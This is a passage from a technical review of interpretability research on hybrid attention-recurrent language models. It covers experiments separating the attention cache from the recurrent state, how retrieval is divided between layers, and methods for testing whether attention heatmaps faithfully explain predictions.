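The models kept most of their exact recall (64 to 98 percent) with only the attention cache, but recalled nothing with only the recurrent state, even from very short lists. For the requested language, the recurrent state alone gave 70 to 79 percent, compared with about 1 percent for the attention cache alone.

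The instruction was still in the attention cache when the models did not follow it. In one example, a model was instructed to use French. With only the attention cache, it answered a greeting with "Hello!", but when asked which language it should answer in, it correctly answered "French". With only the recurrent state, it answered "Bonjour!" and "Français". Qwen3.5-9B showed this contrast clearly over twenty languages, naming the language in English 90 percent of the time with only the attention cache. Falcon-H1-3B did not show it clearly on this question, although it did on the larger language task.

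Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that emptying one memory puts the model in an unnatural state. The two memories normally change together at every token, so part of the collapse could come from the mismatch between them instead of from missing information. They therefore also ran a test with two contexts, each with its own dictionary and requested language. They combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from the other and asked a single question. In at least 99 percent of trials with these two models, the reply gave the value from the context that supplied the attention cache, in the language requested in the context that supplied the recurrent state.

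The swap is a more natural test because both memories come from real text, though no single text would produce that pair. It also tests something slightly different, because both contexts contained a dictionary. The result shows that the attention cache determines the model's answer when the two memories conflict about a value, but the recurrent state may still hold information about that value.

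A software problem could easily make such experiments show no effect when there is one. Many public programs for hybrid models ignore a restored recurrent state, without an error message, when the question is fed in several tokens at once. Afendulev and colleagues found this in one model, where restoring the state did not change the output at all until they fed in the question one token at a time. They checked every model for the problem before recording results.

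The attention cache and the recurrent state had less distinct roles in larger models. With the attention cache alone, Falcon-H1 used the requested language 1 percent of the time at 3 billion parameters, 5 percent at 7 billion and 25 percent at 34 billion. With the recurrent state alone, the rate fell from 79 to 61 to 41 percent across the same sizes. For persona, the attention cache was slightly more effective than the recurrent state at 7 billion parameters and clearly more so at 34 billion. Qwen3.5 changed less, and at 27 billion parameters it still used the requested language 83 percent of the time with the recurrent state alone and 8 percent with the attention cache alone.

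The results for the largest models come from a single run each, so the trend is uncertain. But the figures for small models may not apply to the 397-billion-parameter version described in the blog post *Qwen3.5*. Exact recall through the recurrent state failed much more consistently. It failed completely in eight of the nine models tested, and the ninth scored 2 percent on one task.

### Remembering "sleep"

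The recurrent state may retain something about a list as a whole even if it can't return a word from it. Afendulev and colleagues tested this with a method from research on human memory. They gave Qwen3.5-4B a list of related words (bed, rest, pillow, dream, blanket, tired, night, snore, nap) and asked whether the exact word "sleep" had been in it. The model correctly answered no when it had only the attention cache, but answered yes when it had only the recurrent state.

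Across a hundred such lists in each of three runs, the model with only its recurrent state accepted listed words 98 percent of the time and the missing related word 87 percent of the time, so it could barely distinguish the two. It accepted a missing unrelated word only 10 percent of the time, so it was not answering yes to everything. With only the attention cache, the model never accepted a missing word, but it failed to recognize 29 percent of the listed words.

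A second test used lists containing words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight" and asked about "sunlight", which was not in the list. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted the missing compound 32 percent of the time. When the list contained only one half of the compound, the rate was 18 percent for one half and 5 percent for the other. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the recurrent state keeps the parts of words but loses how they were combined.

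Both effects are clearer in some models than in others. Qwen3.5-27B accepted related words that were missing from the list 29 percent of the time with either memory alone, and one half of a compound misled it about as often as both halves. Still, in the smaller Qwen models the recurrent state seems to hold the topic of a list better than its individual words. The LSTM studied by Khandelwal and colleagues similarly used distant text as a general indication of the topic. The list's influence comes from its nine words together, so no single square of a heatmap would show it, even if the recurrent layers had a heatmap.

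### Does lookup happen only in attention layers?

Michalak and Abreu had already argued for a strict division in 2025. They asked two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6 to find a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays. They then switched off all the attention heads except those whose weights were most concentrated.

With all attention heads off, every model scored 0 percent, even when the prompt repeated the text and question. With about 15 percent of its heads on, Jamba found the sentence almost perfectly and scored only six points lower than the full model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Removing all the heads lowered the MMLU score by about 42 points, but lowered the score on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, by only 6.6 points. Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on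 attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to it.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported in these models, but the second half doesn't follow. Michalak and Abreu switched off only attention heads, so their experiment shows that the recurrent layers cannot replace attention, but not whether attention also needs the recurrent layers.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) tested this in *Who Asks, Who Answers* by removing recurrent layers. Their prompts contained eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and a question about one of them. When they removed only the first recurrent layer and left all the attention layers in place, accuracy fell to 5 percent or less. But Qwen3.5-9B still answered every question correctly when they replaced its first three recurrent layers with a fixed linear transformation applied to each token separately, so the first layer was not necessarily storing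 the pairs.

Three recurrent layers in the middle of the model, immediately before the attention layer that first looks up the answer, had a more specific effect. Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions and copied these layers' output at the final token from the first prompt to the second. In 99 percent of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Copying only the layers' recurrent states just before the final token had the same effect.

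The recurrent layers could have been affecting either the query or the stored keys. Zeng and colleagues separated the two by taking one from a run without these three layers and the other from the original run. When the query came from the run without the layers, the right entry got the largest weight in only about half the prompts. When the keys came from that run, it got the largest weight every time. In this model, then, the recurrent layers affect attention mainly through the query.

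Removing these layers also showed that a plot of one attention layer can mislead. The next attention layer's weight on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy on the main set of prompts stayed at 100 percent. Later attention layers found the entry instead, although the model's preference for the right answer was half as strong. In a smaller version, Qwen3.5-0.8B, later layers compensated less, and accuracy fell to 13 percent.

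*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studies questions that need two lookups. For example, a story states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and the question is where the ball is. The model must first find the name "Alice", which the question doesn't mention, and then use it to find the garden.

Kale and colleagues copied the state at the final token from one story into another that placed Alice somewhere else. When they copied it just before a certain late attention layer, the model's preference shifted toward Alice's place in the new story, so the state was carrying her name. When they copied it after that layer, the preference shifted toward the answer from the old story. In Nvidia's Nemotron-H, attention layers accounted for 95 percent of this change from name to answer, although they are only 4 of the 28 layers that combine information across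 tokens. Changing the outputs of selected recurrent layers could partly switch the lookup from Alice to Bob. The researchers therefore describe a handoff, in which recurrent layers carry the name forward and attention uses it.

They also found some lookup in the two to eight recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer in the hybrids they tested. In the main test, they gave these layers recurrent states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped locations, so that Alice was in the kitchen. This raised the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in four of seven hybrids. In Nemotron-H, swapping two locations irrelevant to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06.

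The effect is real but usually small. If the odds favored "garden" by 150 to 1, a factor of 2.7 would reduce them to about 55 to 1, and the model would still answer "garden". When Kale and colleagues also left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, exchanging the places made "kitchen" the top answer in 22 percent more of the stories for Nemotron-H, but in only 1.4 percent more for the weakest of the four hybrids. Nemotron-H showed no such lookup when the answers were numbers. A model's design does not predict the effect either, since one hybrid showed it but the larger model from which Nvidia had derived that hybrid did not.

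### How far the findings conflict

The results of Afendulev and colleagues and of Zeng and colleagues are consistent. Even when the recurrent state is emptied after the dictionary, the recurrent layers still process the question that follows, which contains the word to look up. So the layers can still help form the query, and attention can find the value.

The lookup after the last attention layer is harder to reconcile with the word "exclusively". But the tests of Afendulev and colleagues scored only exact answers, so a shift in the odds that left the top answer unchanged would have counted as zero. The models also differ. RecurrentGemma-9B, which Michalak and Abreu tested, as did Kale and colleagues, showed no lookup after attention. Its recurrent state is a vector that the model updates entry by entry, so the state has no stored keys for a query to match.

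It is therefore wrong to say, as a general rule, that recurrent layers contribute nothing in hybrids, but the claim that exact recall requires attention has held up well. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reaches a similar position using hybrids that keep only the attention heads a transformer had used for retrieval. Those heads preserved most of the retrieval ability, but a few recurrent heads still affected it.

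*Shifting Mechanisms* sorts retrieval into three known kinds, but nearly half the predictions of RecurrentGemma and Granite-4.0-H fit none of them, so there may be other mechanisms as well.

### Ordinary text

Looking up a fact is only a small part of language modelling. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled either the attention or the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 and measured the increase in average negative log probability. On questions that required retrieval, disabling attention raised it by 5.3 and disabling recurrence by 1.5. On book text, disabling recurrence had the larger effect, an increase of 3.7 compared with 1.3 for attention. If the logarithms are natural, an increase of 1.3 multiplies perplexity by less than 4, and an increase of 3.7 by about 40.

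Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, found the same order in two small models, using Wikipedia text:

| Model | Full model | Without attention | Without recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 625 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 17.7 | 295 |

These perplexities may exaggerate the importance of recurrence in Qwen, because removing recurrence meant skipping 18 whole layers, while removing attention meant skipping 6. Borobia and colleagues also removed layers at random as a control. One random set of six included the first layer, which is recurrent, and perplexity rose to 204,370. The sets without that layer averaged 350, less than the 625 for the six attention layers. Much of the table's perplexity for removing recurrence may therefore come from losing the first layer alone.

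Zeng and colleagues' linear replacement suggests that some of this damage has little to do with losing access to earlier tokens. Their model's perplexity rose from 10.6 to 44.7 when the first three recurrent layers could no longer use earlier tokens, and to about 60,000 when they removed those layers entirely. Most of the damage from removal thus came from losing a transformation of the current token, which needs no memory. The Falcon comparison is fairer because each block has one path of each kind and Borobia and colleagues removed an equal number of both.

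A test that blocks only the flow of information from earlier text avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues (2026) divided each prompt into a source text and a question, and let information pass between them through attention only or through recurrence only. Over several sets of questions, Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2 percent correctly with both routes, 20.2 percent with attention only and 5.1 percent with recurrence only. When the answer appeared word for word in the source, attention alone retained 63 percent of the model's accuracy; when it did not, attention alone retained 46 percent. It retained 60 percent on questions that required one piece of evidence and 50 percent on those that required several.

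The balance between attention and recurrence also depends on training. Ordinary fine-tuning on such questions raised accuracy with attention alone to 25.0 percent and left accuracy with recurrence alone at 5.0 percent. Lee and colleagues then added a training objective that hid the source text from attention, forcing the model to rely on its recurrent state. Overall accuracy was 3.9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The recurrent layers can evidently carry more useful information than the original model had learned to use.

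Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a less drastic change in *Beyond K/V Caches*. They converted the memories of Qwen3.5-4B into a form that the 27-billion-parameter version could continue from, then replaced parts of the result with what the larger model would have computed itself. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the larger model's normal ones, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.59 with nothing replaced, 0.34 with only the attention cache replaced, 0.10 with only the recurrent matrices replaced, and 0.02 with both replaced. Replacing the recurrent matrices may have helped more just because their conversion was less accurate, and Cai and colleagues warn against treating the figures as separate contributions.

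They also showed how influence can move between memories. Besides its matrix, each recurrent layer in Qwen3.5 keeps a short record of the last four positions. When they erased only this record in the 9-billion-parameter version, new tokens soon refilled it, but later predictions remained slightly off. By then the error had spread to the recurrent matrices, and restoring those removed most of the error in the predictions.

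### What a heatmap can locate

A hybrid's attention weights can be good evidence of where the model found a fact. Michalak and Abreu changed the weights in RecurrentGemma-2B while it was writing its answer. Blocking attention to the hidden sentence reduced the model's score from 50.3 to 3.7 percent, and blocking attention to everything else raised it to 85.7 percent. Few of the LSTM heatmaps had such direct support. At the start of the answer, the weights within the sentence also peaked on the word that the model had to produce next.

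Finding where a model looks up a fact requires examining all the attention layers, since the first one to retrieve it may not be the one the answer depends on. The earliest layers may be of little help. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) reports that attention layers at the front of a hybrid spread their weights almost evenly, as they do in an ordinary transformer. In RecurrentGemma, attention covers only the latest 2,048 tokens, so a fact further back has no attention weight.

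Even a correct attention heatmap doesn't explain why the model looked up an entry. When Zeng and colleagues copied the recurrent layers' output from one prompt to another, the large weight moved to the entry for the other question. A heatmap would have shown the new entry, but not that the recurrent output had changed.

The language of a reply is harder still to explain from attention weights. Suppose a hybrid answers in French and the heatmap has a dark square on the word "French" in the instruction. The square would be weak evidence that attention had determined the language, because the smaller models, with only their attention cache, could often retrieve that word and still answer in English. Without a dark square, the instruction could still have affected the reply through the recurrent state. The same applies to a persona, and probably to tone, which these experiments did not test separately.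 A dark square on "French" might be somewhat stronger evidence in Falcon-H1-34B, where attention alone produced the requested language a quarter of the time.

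## How can a heatmap be tested before it is used as an explanation?

The most direct way to test a heatmap is to remove an earlier word, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes. If the words with the darkest squares are also the ones whose removal matters most, there is some reason to treat the heatmap as an explanation. Most of the recent tests of this kind used transformers. In those models, the words with the highest attention weights are often more useful than randomly chosen words, but the result can depend on whether the researchers delete words or replace them.

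### Testing one prediction

For a single token generated by a recurrent model, the test has five steps:

1. Record the token's log probability and the attention weights behind it.
2. Remove one earlier word, or put another word in its place.
3. Run the model again from that point. The hidden states before the altered word stay the same, but every later state can change, and so can the attention weights.
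4. Record how far the log probability of the same token falls.
5. Restore the word, repeat the test for each of the other earlier words, and compare the ranking by drop with the ranking by weight.

With thirty earlier words, the reruns take 435 updates of the recurrent state in total, so the test is cheap for an LSTM. Spearman's rank correlation is a common way to compare the two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

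Here $n$ is the number of words and $d_j$ is the difference between word $j$'s two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Word | Attention weight | Rank | Drop in log probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Third | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 |

The squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, so $\rho$ is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. If the logarithms are natural, removing the second word cuts the token's probability by 59 percent, while removing the first word, which has the darkest square, cuts it by only 10 percent.

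One such result is weak evidence, because three words have only six possible orders and half of them give a rank correlation of −0.5 or lower. The test therefore needs many predictions, preferably with longer histories. Rank correlation also counts every square equally, but readers mostly look at the darkest ones, so it helps to remove the few words with the largest weights together and record that drop too.

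Some decisions are best made before looking at the results. The plain attention model gives the current word no weight, so that word can't be in the ranking, but its effect is worth reporting because removing it may lower the token's probability the most. Removing a word can also make the token more probable. If the claim is that the model used the word, only the absolute size of the change matters. Because the same attention weights serve every possible next word, it helps to measure the change in the whole distribution as well as the drop for one token.

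### Altering the weight, the stored state or the word

Removing a word from the input has a different effect from removing its attention weight or its stored state. In the earlier worked example, each state keeps 80 percent of the previous one, and the output is 5.12 if every word's input is 1. The table shows how much the output drops after each change, with negative numbers for rises.

| Word | Attention weight | Weight set to 0, others rescaled | Stored state set to 0 | Input word set to 0 |
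|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.09 | 0.36 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

Altering the attention weights, as in the 2019 permutation and adversarial tests, shows whether the output depends on how the model distributes attention across the stored states. Altering a stored state shows whether the information retrieved from that position matters. Most readers take a heatmap to mean that the model made its prediction because of a particular word, and only altering that input word tests this claim. The other two tests would suggest that the first word has almost no influence.

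Comparing the effects of blanking a word's stored state and deleting the word itself can also show which route the word's information took through the model.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, altered stored vectors in four transformers of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of selected tokens to zero in every layer and measured the change in perplexity. Raw attention weights were the worst of four guides to which tokens mattered. The best guide also took into account each value vector's length and its direction relative to the layer's output $o$:

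$$c_j = \alpha_j\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\,\cos(o, v_j)$$

In a transformer, this kind of removal comes close to deleting the token, because later positions can get information about it only through attention. In a recurrent model, later positions could still get that information through the hidden state.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, report a philosophical objection to all such tests. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten argue that attention can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can intervene on it while keeping every other variable the same. That seems too strong for an LSTM with one attention layer, where a program can overwrite the weights without changing any hidden state. Any resulting change in the output is an effect of the weights. The objection is stronger when attention feeds back into the recurrence, because overwriting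 the weights then changes later hidden states too.

### Deletion and replacement can disagree

Deleting "key" from "the key to the cabinets" leaves "the to the cabinets", a phrase that probably did not appear in the model's training data. Part of any drop may come from the unfamiliar phrasing, as Bastings and Filippova acknowledge for all methods that erase words. In a model with a fixed window, like that of Tran and colleagues, deleting a word also brings an older word into the window.

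Replacing a word keeps the length of the text, but the new word has effects of its own. Replacing "key" with "keys" tests whether the model used its grammatical number, while replacing it with "lamp" keeps the number and tests whether it mattered that the thing was a key. Each result compares the original word with a particular substitute, so it is safer to average over several substitutes. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the padding token, which may not be neutral because a model may have learned that padding marks the beginning of a text.

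In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested how much this choice matters, using seven language models on four English classification tasks. For each text, they kept the 20 percent of tokens with the most attention, averaged over all layers and heads, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that preserved the model's answer less well than the high-attention tokens did, so 50 percent is chance.

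| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7 | 42.7 |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention appears to be a good guide when tested by deletion but worse than chance when tested by replacement. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55 percent as positive evidence. Attention met that standard under both methods in 15 of 28 combinations of model and task, under only one method in 5, and under neither in 8.

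The study recommends reporting both figures and treating the gap as uncertainty. This is sensible, but agreement between the two isn't proof either, because both methods damage four fifths of the text. The study also tests whether a few tokens are enough to preserve an answer, not how much one word influenced it. Most of the models are transformers, and none is an LSTM. Averaging over all heads may also hide a head whose weights would have done better.

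The random sets are the most useful part of the design because almost any removal hurts a prediction, so a large drop alone is poor evidence. In a further experiment on the written reasoning steps of ten larger models, Basu and Chakraborty compared their test with an older benchmark that has no random baseline. The two gave different results about whether the steps were necessary in 44 percent of cases, and in 92 percent of those cases only the older benchmark classified the steps as necessary.

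On sentence pairs, three of the models showed no detectable correlation between the win rate and how much the heatmaps overlapped with the words people had highlighted, so comparing heatmaps with human judgement could not replace the test.

(Another approach, F-Fidelity, first trains the model on damaged text so that removal no longer surprises it. As with the retrained LSTMs, the result then describes the new model.)

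### Redundant words and local gradients

Removing one word at a time can miss a word's influence when another word has the same effect. Suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are", and two plural words each add 5 to its score for "are". The probability of "are" is then $\sigma(10)$, or 0.99995. Removing either word lowers the log probability by only 0.007, because the other still keeps the score at 5, but removing both lowers it by 0.69.

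Thirty words make 435 pairs to test, and larger groups soon become too numerous. Repeatedly removing a random half of the words takes fewer tests, though it leaves text that is even less natural. Each word is then sometimes removed along with its partner, and in this example its average effect is 0.35.

Gradients avoid damaged text because they need no removal. Multiplying the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to a word's embedding $x_i$ by the embedding itself gives a score for the word:

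$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x)\cdot x_i$$

Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, or how much the output responds to a change in a word, from saliency, or how much the actual word contributed to the output. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, and the product of the gradient and the input is meant to measure saliency. But both describe only the effect of tiny changes to the actual input, and when a model is nearly certain, such changes make almost no difference. In the example with two plural words, each word gets a score of 0.0002.

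Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient over $m$ steps between a baseline $b$, such as all zeros, and the real input:

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\Big(b + \frac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big)$$

Here the two words get about 0.35 each, which adds up to the full 0.69. But the scores depend on the baseline, and the points between the baseline and the input are not embeddings of real text.

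The difference also matters in real LSTMs. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) trained an LSTM and a transformer on Wikipedia text, then gave each a new output layer that predicted only the grammatical number of the next verb or the gender of the next pronoun. A method passed if it gave its highest score to a noun that matched the prediction rather than one that conflicted with it. The table gives the percentage of cases each method passed. SmoothGrad, in the third column, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

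| Model and test | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, verb number in news sentences | 45.2 | 78.0 | 81.6 |
| LSTM, pronoun gender in long documents | 28.8 | 79.9 | 58.5 |
| Transformer, verb number | 55.1 | 84.2 | 73.4 |
| Transformer, pronoun gender | 67.4 | 95.6 | 82.9 |

A random choice would pass about half the time, so the simplest gradient method did worse than chance in the LSTM. Ding and Koehn suspect that recurrence weakens the gradient over long distances, which would explain why the LSTM falls furthest behind on long documents. They acknowledge that the test measures only plausibility, meaning whether the scores match what people expect. A model can predict the right verb from a noun that isn't the subject, and a method that showed this faithfully would fail the test.

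### Four controls

Even if a removal test finds that large weights go with large drops, researchers still need to rule out more mundane reasons for this pattern before the heatmap can count as an explanation.

The simplest control is to replace every attention weight with $1/n$, keep the hidden states, and measure how much the token's log probability changes. Rank correlation can't be used here because equal weights have no ranking. If the log probability hardly changes, the model did not need the preferences that the heatmap shows. Salton and Kelleher's averaging model suggests that this could happen often in LSTMs.

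Recency is harder to exclude. Attention and influence both tend to fall with distance, so they can correlate even if the weights contain no other information. To control for this, one can rank the words by distance alone and compute the same correlation. If distance and the weights both give 0.6, the heatmap predicts influence no better than distance does. One can also subtract the average weight and the average drop at each distance and correlate what is left. Test sentences can also separate recency from relevance if they have a misleading noun between the subject and the verb. Ding and Koehn included a rule that always picks the nearest noun. It passed about half the time on news sentences, but on sentences built with a misleading noun, it passed only 14 percent of the time when the model chose the right verb.

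Another control is to repeat the whole test on models trained from other random seeds. The individual heatmaps may differ, but the agreement between weights and drops should recur. Ding and Koehn did something close to this when they trained an LSTM with one layer fewer to imitate their original. On news sentences where the original predicted the right number, the integrated-gradient scores of the two models had a correlation of only 0.55. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared different language models on yes-or-no questions. The models' agreement about the effect of removing text was 0.451 for sentences but only 0.168 for single words, while the agreement between their attention weights hardly changed. Models can therefore have similar heatmaps even when the same words influence them quite differently.

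Finally, the best protection against cherry-picking is to draw the sentences at random before anyone sees a heatmap. It makes sense to draw the positions within the sentences at random too, and to report common and rare words separately, since an LSTM uses much less history to predict "the" than to predict a name.

### Predicting removal effects from the weights

How well attention predicts influence depends on what happens after the weighted sum. *Differential Backpack Language Models* gives an unusually clean case.

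The language models in this 2026 paper predict from a weighted sum of vectors for the possible senses of earlier words, and the weights can be negative. When the output was linear in those weights, each vector's computed contribution exactly matched the effect of removing it. With a nonlinear layer added, the rank correlation between contribution and effect fell to 0.77–0.82. Removing the ten largest contributions lowered the log probability of the next word by 3.7, compared with 0.01 for ten random ones.

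Ordinary transformers are much less tidy. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, split the final scores $z$ of a small transformer, OPT-125M, into a part $z'_k$ for each earlier token and a remainder from the biases. They subtracted one token's part and measured the change in the log probability of the next word:

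$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k = \log_2 P(w \mid z) - \log_2 P(w \mid z - z'_k)$$

In two collections of text, this measure correlated weakly with attention weights averaged over the heads of each layer. The correlation was strongest in the first layer, where the vectors have not yet mixed. Gradients did somewhat better, but they shrink toward zero when the model is confident.

The measure uses the attention weights that the model computed with the word present, so it leaves out any influence the word had by changing those weights. Deleting the word and running the model again would include that influence. A weak correlation between the measure and attention is more striking because the weights are held fixed.

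Oh and Schuler also found that the best predictor of which words had the most influence was how often two words occur together, as with "medical" and "hospital", followed by grammatical relations. They suggest that apparent links between a model's predictions and grammar may partly reflect such word pairs. The same explanation was hard to rule out for the German verbs and particles that Tran and colleagues studied. In Oh and Schuler's results, direct objects were an exception. The measure picked out the related word in 70 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for a random choice, although these pairs did not occur together especially often.

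Poor raw weights can still contain useful information. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, treated each attention head as a separate clue and learned how far to trust it. Their method, AT2, gives a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, the score

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, they removed random halves of the sources from 2,000 texts, 32 times each, and fitted the scores to the resulting changes in the probability of the model's answer.

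On new texts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues predicted the effects of removals about as well as methods that needed dozens of removals for each text. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average over heads predicted them poorly. For a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image.

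All three models were transformers, and the method would not transfer easily to an LSTM. A model with a single attention head has only one coefficient, which rescales every score and can't improve the ranking. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also removed sources by blocking attention to them, but in a recurrent model information from those sources could still pass through the hidden state. A version for hybrid models would have to remove the words from the input and probably add features from the recurrent layers, such as the weights computed from their gates. Even then, a sum of separate scores couldn't represent redundant words, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge in noting that attention weights miss interactions between tokens.

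### Should input attribution replace attention?

Bastings and Filippova ask both sides of the 2019 dispute why anyone should use attention as an explanation if people judge it by removal and gradients. They observe that most researchers want to know which input words mattered to a prediction, and that the intended reader is usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. They see no good argument for using attention for that purpose. Input attribution follows the whole computation from the words to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in that computation, where the vectors may already mix information from different words. Gradients also require little extra compute, since they take only one additional backward pass.

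The argument is convincing for the question they pose, and more so for recurrent models, where the direct path never appears in the heatmap. But this doesn't mean that every attribution method will do better than attention. In the deletion tests of Basu and Chakraborty, gradient scores did worse than random sets in 14 of 28 combinations, while attention did so in only 4. On several film reviews, the gradient ranked the word "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous". The recommendation should therefore be to use a method that has passed a test on the model in question. For an LSTM, simple removal often takes little enough compute to be practical, and contextual decomposition is another option when the question is about a phrase.

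*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, gives two replies to critics of attention as an explanation. Models learn attention anyway, so it would be convenient if the weights could also serve as explanations, and the dispute has already led to models with more faithful weights. Neither reply shows that attention identifies the important words better than other methods do. The survey makes a stronger point, that gradients and similar methods can also mislead, so disagreement with them doesn't prove attention wrong.

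The best defense of attention weights is that they help researchers study what attention does inside a model. Bastings and Filippova accept this as a legitimate aim, and input attribution can't achieve it. For example, removing "French" from a hybrid model's instructions can show that the word mattered, but not whether its influence passed through the attention cache or the recurrent state. The attention weights can suggest which layers and positions to alter first to find out.
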